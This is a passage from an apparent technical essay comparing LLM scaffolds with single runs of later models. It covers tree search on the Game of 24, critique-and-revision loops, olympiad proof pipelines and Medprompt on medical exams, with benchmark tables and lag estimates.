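Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each resulting position three times. A position was "sure" if GPT-4 could quickly find a way to finish, as with 5, 5 and 14 (5 + 5 + 14 = 24). It was "impossible" if the numbers were clearly too small or too large, as with 1, 2 and 3. Everything else was "maybe". If the program kept 4, 4 and 10 as one of its five positions, GPT-4 could propose 10 − 4 = 6 in the second round and 4 × 6 = 24 in the third.

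The ratings don't have to be accurate, as long as at least one of the five positions kept is solvable. But this version of the search never goes back to a position it has dropped, so if all five are dead ends, the search fails.

The test set consisted of 100 fairly hard puzzles, ranked 901 to 1,000 out of 1,362 by how long people take to solve them.

| Method, all with GPT-4 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
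| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote over 100 chains of thought | 9.0% |
| Up to ten revisions, with feedback on whether the answer is right | 27% |
| Tree, keeping one position | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five positions | 74% |
| At least one of 100 chains of thought is right | 49% |

The last row shows what a perfect verifier could achieve with 100 chains, and the tree scored 25 points higher. Per puzzle, the tree generated slightly fewer tokens (about 5,500 compared with 6,700) but cost more ($0.74 compared with $0.47). Most chains of thought fail at the first move, so 100 of them mostly repeat bad openings.

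Davidson and colleagues estimate that the search made roughly 280 calls per puzzle, based on about 70 positions, each needing one call to propose moves and three to rate the position. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 109. The difference may be partly because a program can request several ratings in one call.

### Reruns and critiques

Others got similar results when they repeated the experiment with GPT-4. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, got 76% on the same 100 puzzles, and Sel and colleagues list the tree search at 69%. Both figures are consistent with the original 74%, because the standard error of a score in this range on 100 puzzles is more than four points.

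Other models scored lower. Mo and Xin (2023), in *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models*, reached 56% with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, got 34% with the newer Llama-3-70B. It would be surprising if the older model were so much better at the game. The two figures are probably not comparable, because the second study changed the prompts and scored the average share of correct answers, which gives no credit for extra attempts at a puzzle.

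Two of these studies also split the work between a strong and a weak model, with similar results.

| Proposes moves | Rates positions | Yao and colleagues | *Reasoning in Token Economies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% | not given |

Using a weaker model to propose moves lowered performance far more than using a weaker model to rate them. In the second study, using GPT-3.5 to rate positions cut the cost of all 100 puzzles from $160 to $34.

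Experiments with Llama models support the same conclusion. When the 70-billion-parameter model proposed moves, tree search solved 33.4% of puzzles with an 8-billion-parameter model rating the moves and 33.8% with the large model rating them. When the small model proposed moves, tree search solved less than 2%, fewer than the small model solved by answering directly. Even with the best model tested, fewer than a quarter of the proposed first and second moves could still lead to 24.

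The ratings still mattered. When a 2-billion-parameter model rated the large model's proposals, the score fell to 10.8%, about the same as with a plain chain of thought. When Chen, Wang and colleagues used a simulated rater with adjustable accuracy, the score rose steadily with its accuracy. Beyond a certain size, the models they tested rated positions about equally well, so swapping one for another made little difference, but a much better rater would have helped.

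The tree also uses more computation, which might explain its advantage. *Reasoning in Token Economies* compared six scaffolds, including the tree, with majority voting at equal budgets, and voting usually did as well or better on tests such as GSM8K and MATH. On the Game of 24 with GPT-4, however, voting levelled off early and the tree won by a wide margin even at the same number of tokens. With GPT-3.5, voting over 100 samples beat the tree. Budget alone therefore doesn't explain the tree's lead with GPT-4, but the tree needed a model that could propose good moves.

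### The same search in one prompt

The first single run to match the tree used the same model, GPT-4, with a different prompt. Algorithm of Thoughts, which first appeared in August 2023, puts five worked searches into the prompt, including their dead ends. In the example that makes 24 from 8, 6, 4 and 4, the search first tries 4 − 4 and abandons it. Later it tries 8 − 6 = 2, which leaves 4, 4 and 2. After rejecting 4 + 4, 4 − 4, 4 × 4 and 4 ÷ 4 as next moves, it tries 4 + 2 = 6, which leaves 6 and 4, and 6 × 4 = 24.

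On another puzzle, 11, 10, 5 and 1, the model with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt made three moves, ended up with 5, and then wrote an expression that it incorrectly set equal to 24. With the worked searches in its prompt, it tried several openings before reaching 11 + 1 = 12, 12 × 10 = 120 and 120 ÷ 5 = 24.

Sel and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 71% of the 100 puzzles this way, using one call and about 1,000 generated tokens per puzzle. In another 7% of puzzles, it found a solution but failed to stop or miswrote the final expression. It ran out of tokens on 9%. Compared with direct answers, the method also raised Claude 3 from 6% to 68% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 6% to 55%.

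On 100 puzzles, 71% and 74% are a statistical tie, so the lag is about three months. The transfer fraction is (71 − 4) / (74 − 4) = 0.96. The single run also generated less than a fifth as many tokens as the tree. GPT-4 could already carry out the search without further training and needed only a written example of one.

The 4% baseline was therefore weak. The chain-of-thought prompt showed GPT-4 three correct equations and an answer, which left no room for a failed attempt, and GPT-4's answers averaged 46 tokens. The tree adds at most three points over the better prompt, compared with 70 over the baseline. The result also contradicts *DeepSeek-R1*'s remark that models without reasoning training lack the ability to backtrack. Such models rarely backtrack unprompted, but GPT-4 did it well enough when given examples.

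### Crosswords

Tree search kept more of its advantage on 5 × 5 crosswords. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest words for the open clues, and the program entered the most promising one. If GPT-4 then judged a remaining clue impossible to fill, the program went back and tried another word. Tree search got 60% of words right across 20 puzzles, compared with 15.6% for chain of thought. It got only 20% when the program couldn't go back.

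Algorithm of Thoughts reached 52% with two calls per puzzle, one to suggest words and one to carry out the search. Sel and colleagues count this as an improvement over Tree of Thoughts, which they list at 46.5%, but Yao and colleagues reported 60% for Tree of Thoughts. This result can't be used to measure the lag, because it falls short of 60% and took two calls instead of a single run.

About half of the model's errors came from entering the wrong word, and a quarter from misreading which letters were already in place, which suggests it had trouble keeping track of the grid. In Tree of Thoughts, the program converted the grid into letter patterns for each clue, so GPT-4 didn't have to track the letters itself. A tree search therefore supplies some of this bookkeeping as well as deciding where to search.

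### Reasoning models on the Game of 24

Reasoning models reach similar scores without worked examples of searches in the prompt, but there seems to be no clean measurement of when the first one did. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports single-run scores of 73% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. In the paper's comparison of five models, DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta scored highest.

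DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 20 months after Tree of Thoughts. If the puzzles were about as hard as the original 100, the lag for an unprompted search is at most 20 months. The lag would be 16 months if o1-preview could already do such a search in September 2024, which seems likely but is unconfirmed. Both figures are several times longer than the three-month lag for a better prompt.

These models still did better with a prompt that encouraged broader exploration. Zeng and colleagues wrote four such prompts and chose one without looking at the correct answers. The chosen prompt raised QwQ-32B's score from 73% to 78% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus's from 76% to 82%.

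### More numbers

Countdown is a generalization of the Game of 24 with a variable target and any quantity of numbers. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) counts the possible constructions for six numbers by multiplying the orders of the numbers, the ways to place brackets and the choices of operation. For n numbers, this is

n! · C(n − 1) · 4ⁿ⁻¹

where C is the Catalan number, which counts the bracketings. The result is 7,680 for four numbers and almost 31 million for six, with some duplicates in both cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

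*LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) tested how well tree searches cope with this growth. It tested Tree of Thoughts, Monte Carlo tree search, which uses a formula to balance promising branches against neglected ones, and a new self-guided search. In the self-guided search, the program keeps a list of untried moves with the model's ratings, but the model decides at each step whether to continue or switch to the best move on the list.

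| Numbers | Constructions | Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4o | Monte Carlo, GPT-4o | Self-guided, GPT-4o | Self-guided, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 192 | 82% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 5 | 430,080 | 9% | 60% | 63% | 71% |
| 7 | 2.7 billion | 0% | 33% | 47% | 79% |

A search that keeps five positions and never goes back works on small trees but fails completely on large ones. The 74% that Tree of Thoughts scored on the Game of 24 is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a harder problem of the same type.

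On problems with seven numbers, letting the model decide when to switch gained 15 points over Monte Carlo search for GPT-4o and 38 points for the reasoning model o3-mini. With o3-mini, the self-guided search solved 25% of 6 × 6 Sudoku puzzles and Monte Carlo search solved 4%. GPT-4o solved almost none with either method. A reasoning model thus seems able to decide when to backtrack, which the program used to do. Herr and colleagues compared the search methods only with one another, not with o3-mini alone, so it is unclear how much of the program's remaining work the model could take over.

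o3-mini did better with seven numbers than with five. Players can leave numbers unused in this version of the game, so a longer list offers more solutions.

### Whether the models search a tree

A reasoning model could match the tree's score by searching in its own text or by being better at guessing the right moves. To find out which, Zeng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map written reasoning as a tree. Each point on the tree is a partial solution, and each step of the text is a move from one point to another. A move can be a calculation, a check of an earlier result, or a return to an earlier point to try something else. On 82 Game of 24 texts that the researchers had constructed to have known maps, Gemini's maps were about 94% similar to the correct ones.

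For the numbers 3, 11, 11 and 12, three models found the same solution, (3 − 11 ÷ 11) × 12 = 24. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to it without checking it. Grok 3 Mini Beta also went straight to it, then checked it. DeepSeek-R1 first tried combinations that gave other totals, such as 11 + 11 + 12 ÷ 3 = 26, and abandoned them.

The averages show the same differences in style. R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta had similar accuracy, but R1 tried more solutions and moved between more distant branches, while a larger share of Grok's attempts were right. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much a model searched.

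Comparing reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts is more informative. Zeng and colleagues paired R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. Within each pair, about the same share of attempted solutions were correct. On this game, at least, the reasoning model solved more puzzles because it made more attempts in one run, and more varied ones. That is good evidence of absorption, since the scaffold was meant to make models try and discard alternatives.

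Reinforcement learning on the game can produce this behaviour without a search program to copy. When Zeng and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on it, the model moved between increasingly distant branches as training went on. On MATH problems, which usually have only one or two routes to a solution, the same kind of training made another model explore less and get more of its attempts right.

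These models search in a less orderly way than the scaffold does. All five sometimes kept searching after finding a correct solution, and sometimes repeated a branch they had already tried. A program that stores every position and checks every result can easily avoid both mistakes. The maps record only what a model writes, which may not be everything that determines its answer.

More exploration still helped. Zeng and colleagues sampled three answers per puzzle and chose the one whose reasoning had moved between the most distant branches. This raised QwQ-32B from 73% to 82% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 76% to 84%, removing a third of each model's errors. Voting over three answers gained at most three points. For this game, a simpler scaffold would probably do better, because a few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24 and prompt the model again if it doesn't.

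## Loops of critique and revision

In a simple revision loop, a program might check whether the model's expression equals 24 and prompt the model again if it doesn't. In a fuller version, the model answers, gets feedback, writes a comment on what went wrong and tries again with the comment in its prompt. The program stops when the feedback is good or after a fixed number of rounds.

The feedback can come from outside the model, for example from running its code on test cases. It can also come from the model itself, when the program asks it to look for mistakes in its own answer. The source matters because revision can do harm as well as good. Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability a, and a round of revision corrects a share c of the wrong answers but spoils a share s of the right ones. The new accuracy is

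a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Revision raises a model's accuracy only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its accuracy before revision, c is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects, and s is the fraction of right answers it spoils. At 50% accuracy, c has to be greater than s. At 95%, c has to be more than 19 times s, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. If outside feedback stops the loop whenever the answer is right, s is zero and accuracy can't fall.

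### Feedback from running code

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known loop with outside feedback. It had GPT-4 write a function and up to six unit tests, then ran the function on those tests. If any failed, GPT-4 read the results, wrote an explanation of the mistake and rewrote the function. The loop did not use the benchmark's own tests, so Shinn and colleagues could report the final function's score as pass@1, although producing it took several calls to GPT-4.

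On HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 80.1% with one sample and 91.0% with Reflexion, which removed 55% of its errors. To find out which part of the loop mattered, Shinn and colleagues translated the 50 hardest problems into the programming language Rust:

| Method, all with GPT-4 | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One sample | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

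Without tests, GPT-4 couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. A difference of eight points is only four problems here, so the ranking of the methods could be partly luck.

The loop also depends on good tests. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong, but on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, 16.3% were wrong, so the loop often stopped too early. It also often continued unnecessarily, since 59% of the MBPP programs that failed GPT-4's tests were correct. Reflexion lowered the MBPP score from 80.1% to 77.1%. It left the HumanEval score of StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, unchanged at 26%.

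Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably the first model to pass 91% on HumanEval in a single run, with 92.0% reported by Anthropic in June 2024. That was 15 months after Reflexion was first published in March 2023. The lag is at most 13 months if Reflexion's 91% came later, which is possible because the version of the paper that reports it also cites work from May 2023. The margin is about two problems out of 164. The transfer fraction is (92.0 − 80.1) / (91.0 − 80.1) = 1.09, but this looks like overtaking rather than transfer, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an ordinary model from another company and could not test its code in a single run.

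### The model as its own critic

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) removed the outside signal. One model writes an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. In one example, the model writes code that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. It then criticizes the code as slow, notes that a formula exists, and rewrites the code to return N(N + 1)/2.

Across seven tasks and three models, the method gained about 20 points on average, but almost nothing in mathematics. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

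| Task | First answer | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a reply in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The conversation scores measure which reply the judges preferred, so a more detailed reply can win without correcting any mistake. In mathematics, the model has to find a specific error, but ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the GSM8K solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points.

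Self-Refine's result on writing text that includes given concepts partly reflects a weak baseline. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noted in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the first prompt did not clearly ask for all the concepts, while the feedback prompt pointed out the missing ones. When they put that requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in one call. Revision with the Self-Refine prompts then lowered the score to 75.1%.

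### Knowing when to stop

Huang, Chen and colleagues also explained why earlier loops had seemed to improve reasoning. Some loops compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as the two matched. Shinn and colleagues had done this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, but not on the programming tests. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran such loops with and without the answer key, for up to two rounds of revision.

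| Model | Test | First answer | Two rounds, own judgment | Up to two rounds, with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without the answer key, revision lowered every score in the table. Some of the drops were small, and the models other than GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test. Still, none of the three feedback prompts tested on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 raised a score. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

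Using the answer key to decide when to stop revising can make almost any second attempt look useful. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program that used the key to keep GPT-3.5's correct answers, and tried two of the other options at random for each wrong one, would correct half of the wrong answers and reach about 88%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with the key, so its reflections added little beyond random guessing.

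Outside feedback can be fair. In the Game of 24, for example, a program can check an answer without knowing the solution. To check the answer to a word problem, however, a program usually needs the correct answer in advance.

### Debate

In a debate, several copies of a model answer, read one another's answers and revise their own. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K. A single answer scored 76.7%. Debate scored 83.2% after one round, which took six responses, and 83.0% after two rounds, which took nine. Majority voting did better with the same number of responses, scoring 82.5% with three, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine.

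Huang, Chen and colleagues concluded that debate works mostly as a kind of vote. This agrees with the five-agent comparison by Choi and colleagues, in which voting also outperformed debate. Copies that read one another's answers are no longer independent, so one copy's persuasive mistake can spread to the others, whereas in a vote it counts only once.

### Revision inside a single run

About a year after this critique, reasoning models were revising their work within a single run, without outside feedback, and scoring far higher than ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero revised its work more as training went on, although nobody had instructed it to.

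Revision probably began to help because of reinforcement learning. Asking a model for problems in an answer makes it more likely to report some, whether or not they exist. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer, so training on many problems should teach the model to correct more of its wrong answers and spoil fewer of its right ones.

In Zeng and colleagues' comparison on the Game of 24, the reasoning models did better by making more attempts, not more accurate ones. This suggests that they solved most of the additional puzzles through such revisions, after at least one failed attempt.

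The Game of 24 is an easy case because simple arithmetic shows whether an attempt has worked. On harder mathematics, the model also has to judge an argument. In Zhao and colleagues' test with pairs of solutions, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash was much better at this than the ordinary version. Better judgment should make revision more useful, though choosing between two finished solutions is easier than noticing a mistake in one.

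### Reasoning models in an explicit loop

If reasoning models judge their own work better, the loop that failed in 2023 should now work as a scaffold too. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, using NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 30 olympiad-level problems. The model wrote 128 proofs for each problem and checked each proof up to 64 times. The program accepted a proof only if every valid check gave it full marks. If no proof passed, the program returned the 32 best to the model with their criticisms, for up to seven rounds of revision.

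They ran the loop with the general model and with two versions that had extra training on proofs. A jury of three models from other companies then graded the accepted proofs out of 210 points.

| Version of the model | Problems accepted, round 1 | Problems accepted, round 8 | Jury points, round 1 | Jury points, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 23 | 34 | 145 |
| Fine-tuned on proofs | 10 | 21 | 70 | 147 |
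| Reinforcement learning on proofs | 7 | 23 | 47 | 152 |

After the first round, the general model had no accepted proof for 25 problems. The loop produced accepted proofs for 18 of them. The accepted proofs averaged 6.3 points out of 7, so most were right.

More samples alone would probably not have done this. In a related experiment, the version with reinforcement learning wrote 128 proofs per problem, and the jury gave 135 points to the ones the model ranked highest. Doubling the number of proofs to 256 raised the total by only four points, to 139. The complete loop, which also submitted its best proof where it had accepted none, scored 180, though the prompts and the number of checks differed somewhat between the two experiments.

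The loop also keeps every version of a proof and its scores, so a bad revision doesn't erase a good proof. In the 2023 experiments, a revised answer replaced the original. Keeping every version lowers s without improving the model.

Strict checking matters too. For the 2026 olympiad, Moshkov and colleagues required full marks in all 16 judgments from two versions of the model. On a sample of 300 mostly difficult cases, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81.3% of the right ones. Requiring full marks in only 14 of the 16 judgments would have accepted 17% of the wrong proofs. They chose the stricter rule because the search ends when a wrong proof is accepted, whereas a right proof that is rejected stays in the pool.

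### Proofs for the 2025 olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, worth seven points each. They have to write complete proofs, so a program can't check an entry by its final number, and a loop that revises proofs in ordinary language has to rely on a model's criticism.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a loop around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without code or web search. The model writes a proof and improves it once. A separate call checks each step of the proof and lists critical errors and gaps. Another call can remove false alarms from the list before the model revises the proof. The program accepts a proof only if it passes five checks. If serious errors remain after many rounds, the program ends the attempt,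 and Huang and Yang rerun the procedure.

They report that the pipeline solved five of the six problems, and that it later did the same with xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Without the pipeline, the models scored 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 21.4% (Grok 4) and 38.1% (GPT-5). These baselines come from *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on newly held competitions. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose one for human graders to mark, so a single run would probably have scored lower. Even against this stronger baseline, five complete solutions would recover about three quarters of the points that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed.

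Some of the gain probably comes from extra computation rather than criticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and Huang and Yang found that its first attempt nearly always used them all. Each further call allowed up to 32,768 more. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, wonder why a capable model should benefit so much from such a simple loop. The token limit is at least part of the reason, and a model with a higher limit would not need a loop to get that part of the gain.

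Gemini first solved Problems 1 and 2 with hints to try induction and analytic geometry, respectively. Later runs solved both without hints but cost more. Huang and Yang published the full proofs, but the IMO did not grade them, and the pair did not report how many complete attempts each proof took. MathArena's independent test of their code, run after its release, is more convincing. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, the code raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved the model from 92nd to third place among 434 contestants.

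### The laboratories' systems in 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five of the six problems in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former IMO medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had official certification. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's silver-medal system a year earlier had relied on formal proofs and a specialized geometry solver, and took two to three days to solve four problems.

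Gemini Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel, so its score does not count as a single run. OpenAI described its entry as an experimental general-purpose reasoning model, which does not specify how many attempts it made per problem. If it made only one, the lag for Huang and Yang's pipeline is about zero, since both results date from the same month. Otherwise, no single run is known to have reached that level in 2025.

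### The 2026 olympiad

Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the IMO's official process had given perfect scores of 42 to two Chinese systems, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the social network company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. Onlinekhabar's *चिनियाँ एआई मोडलले बनायो नयाँ रेकर्ड, गणित ओलम्पियाडमा शतप्रतिशत अंक* (2026) quotes Xiaohongshu as saying that it generated proofs with an agent-based reasoning system, so its system was a scaffold of some kind.

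The investor Deedy Das also reported perfect scores for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. These are weaker evidence because AI agents based on Claude did the grading, and models can grade too generously. In Moshkov and colleagues' experiment, their own verifier and a jury of outside models both estimated that the Nemotron system had earned about 32 points, but the official graders awarded 30. On Problems 3 and 6, both gave credit for arguments that earned only one point each.

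Thirty points were still enough for gold, one above the threshold. The Nemotron system sampled 384 proofs per problem from three versions of the model in its first round, and up to 192 revisions in each later round. It used about 2.3 billion tokens in all. Three of its four complete solutions came from the first round, before any revision, and the fourth, for Problem 2, needed a second round. Most of the points at the contest therefore came from sampling in parallel and strict checking. Revision mattered more in the earlier experiment with 30 problems, where one round raised the same three-model system from 13 accepted problems to 23.

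*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares scaffolds by testing the same models on the 2026 problems with AutoFyn, a program for running agents on long tasks, and with each company's own coding agent. A proof earned seven points if it was complete and none otherwise. Models audited one another's proofs, and three former IMO medalists reviewed the audits. AutoFyn raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 points to 32.0, recovering 53% of the points it had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems with either program.

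| System | Points out of 42 | Grading | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | MathArena's human graders | 32 in parallel, one chosen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's pipeline | 35, for five solutions | Unofficial | Repeated runs with revision |
| Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Official | Parallel |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Former medalists | Unclear |
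| **2026** | | | |
| Nemotron system | 30 | Official | Parallel, with revision |
| dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Official | Agent system, details unclear |
| Celia | 42 | Official | Unclear |
| GLM 5.2 with AutoFyn | 32.0 | AI audits, reviewed by medalists | Agent program |
| Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's coding agent | 42 | AI audits, reviewed by medalists | Agent program |

None of these results clearly came from a single run. Claude Fable 5 probably comes closest, because it needed only a general coding agent and did no better with the more elaborate program. But it was tested on different problems from those of 2025, so its score can't show that a single run has matched Huang and Yang's pipeline.

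These loops also have limits on the hardest problems. Huang and Yang's pipeline failed on Problem 6 in 2025 with all three models. In the AutoFyn comparison, Claude Fable 5 solved Problem 3, but all 18 runs with models below the frontier failed on it, whichever program controlled them. The scaffold helped GLM 5.2 write complete proofs of problems within its ability, but it did not make up for the weaker model on Problem 3.

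## Prompting pipelines and instructions to reason

A prompting pipeline works mostly by choosing what goes into the prompt, whereas a revision loop works on what the model has already written. The best-known example is Medprompt, which was designed for multiple-choice exams. In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues used it to raise GPT-4's score on MedQA to 90.2%, the first result above 90% on that test (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*).

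### How Medprompt works

In Medprompt, GPT-4 first answers each question in MedQA's training set and writes out its reasoning, and the program discards the questions GPT-4 got wrong. A second model then converts each remaining question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions about similar things have vectors that are close together.

For each test question, the program finds the five training questions with the closest vectors and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning and answers. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a new order each time, and the program returns the most common answer. The shuffling helps because GPT-4 is slightly more likely to choose options in certain positions, regardless of their content.

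Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* gives the score after each addition:

| What GPT-4 gets | MedQA score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples with answers | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| Five random examples with GPT-4's reasoning | 87.3% | 3.4 |
| Five similar examples with GPT-4's reasoning | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| The same, with a vote over five shuffled versions | 90.2% | 1.8 |

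Adding the parts in a different order would have given somewhat different gains. Only the setup in the last row needs more than one model call per test question.

The reasoning in the examples helped most, and GPT-4's own reasoning worked better than that of clinical experts (86.9% compared with 83.8%, using five fixed examples and no vote). In one example, the question is which muscle to use in treating a runner's rib problem. The experts immediately pick the only option that attaches to the relevant ribs. GPT-4 first names the muscle that would normally matter, notes that it isn't among the options, and then explains why another could be used instead. Nori and colleagues suggest that such explanations may suit the model better.

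Medprompt also worked on questions that were not used to develop it. Nori and colleagues set aside 20% of each of their nine medical tests until the pipeline was finished, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest. On exams in other fields, including law, accounting and electrical engineering, Medprompt raised scores by an average of 7.3 points over asking the question alone.

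### A single run of o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview ten months after Medprompt. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, reported that the model scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt and no examples. That figure appears to include a vote, because Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* reports a score of 94.9% without voting and a gain of 1.1 points from a vote over 15 runs.

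The single-run score is therefore 94.9%, which is 4.7 points above Medprompt's 90.2%. The lag is ten months, and the transfer fraction is (94.9 − 81.7) / (90.2 − 81.7) = 1.55. Google's Med-Gemini had reached 91.1% earlier in 2024, but it searched the web while answering.

Reasoning training probably accounts for most of the improvement. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training and was released a month before o1-preview, scored 84.4% when given only the question, less than three points above GPT-4. Medprompt raised its score to about 92%, still removing roughly half of its errors, much as it had for GPT-4.

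A single run of o1-preview on all 1,273 questions cost about $100, compared with about $200 for Medprompt with the GPT-4 version it was built on. Since o1-preview cost more per token, it probably used fewer tokens in total. Medprompt with GPT-4o cost less than either.

MedQA is an old public test, so o1-preview might have seen its questions in training. To check, Nori and colleagues used 275 questions, left in Japanese, from Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the model's training cutoff. o1-preview scored 95.6% in a single run and 98.2% with voting. GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7%, as did GPT-4o without any examples. The single run of o1-preview beat them by only eight questions, but the result makes it unlikely that memorized answers explain its performance.

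Medprompt kept its lead on one test, the clinical knowledge questions in MMLU, where GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 95.8% and o1-preview scored 93.6%. Microsoft labels o1-preview's results here as voted, so the lack of a vote can't explain its lower score. The gap is only about six questions, so it could be chance, or such questions may depend more on recalling facts, which similar examples might supply. On the third step of the US medical licensing exam, o1-preview did no better than the original GPT-4 on the self-assessment questions (80.7% compared with 81.3%) but much better on the sample exam (96.4% compared with 89.8%).

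### Testing the parts on o1-preview

Nori and colleagues then tested parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview. They also tried a tailored prompt, which described the exam in more detail and told the model to think "deeply and thoroughly". The table shows the change in points relative to a single run with a plain prompt.

| Test | Single run | Random examples | Similar examples | Vote over 5 | Vote over 15 | Tailored prompt |
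|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.9% | −1.4 | −2.2 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.6% | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | 81.4% | 0.0 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| US licensing exam, sample questions | 94.0% | −0.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| US licensing exam, self-assessment | 91.8% | −1.0 | −0.6 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Japanese licensing exam | 95.6% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 |

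Examples lowered o1-preview's score on four of the six tests. The largest drop came from using examples similar to the question on MedQA, where they had helped GPT-4. The comparison is inexact because the published template for o1-preview seems to include only questions and answers, whereas GPT-4's examples also included its reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how GPT-4's written reasoning, the most useful part of Medprompt, would have affected o1-preview.

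Voting helped on all six tests, although the 0.1-point gain on MMLU means little. With 15 runs, it removed 11% to 34% of the errors. The gains on MedQA may have been close to the limit, because Google researchers had found that some of its questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key.

Nori and colleagues say o1-preview doesn't need an instruction to reason step by step, citing OpenAI's advice to users, but they did not test one separately. They did compare a prompt that asked for an answer as quickly as possible with one that asked the model to take its time. The second prompt made the model use more reasoning tokens and had a small effect on scores, raising MedQA from 94.3% to 95.1% and lowering MMLU by 0.2 points. Even when told to hurry, o1-preview did better on MedQA than GPT-4 with Medprompt, so it didn't need an instruction to reason.

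### Why examples can do harm

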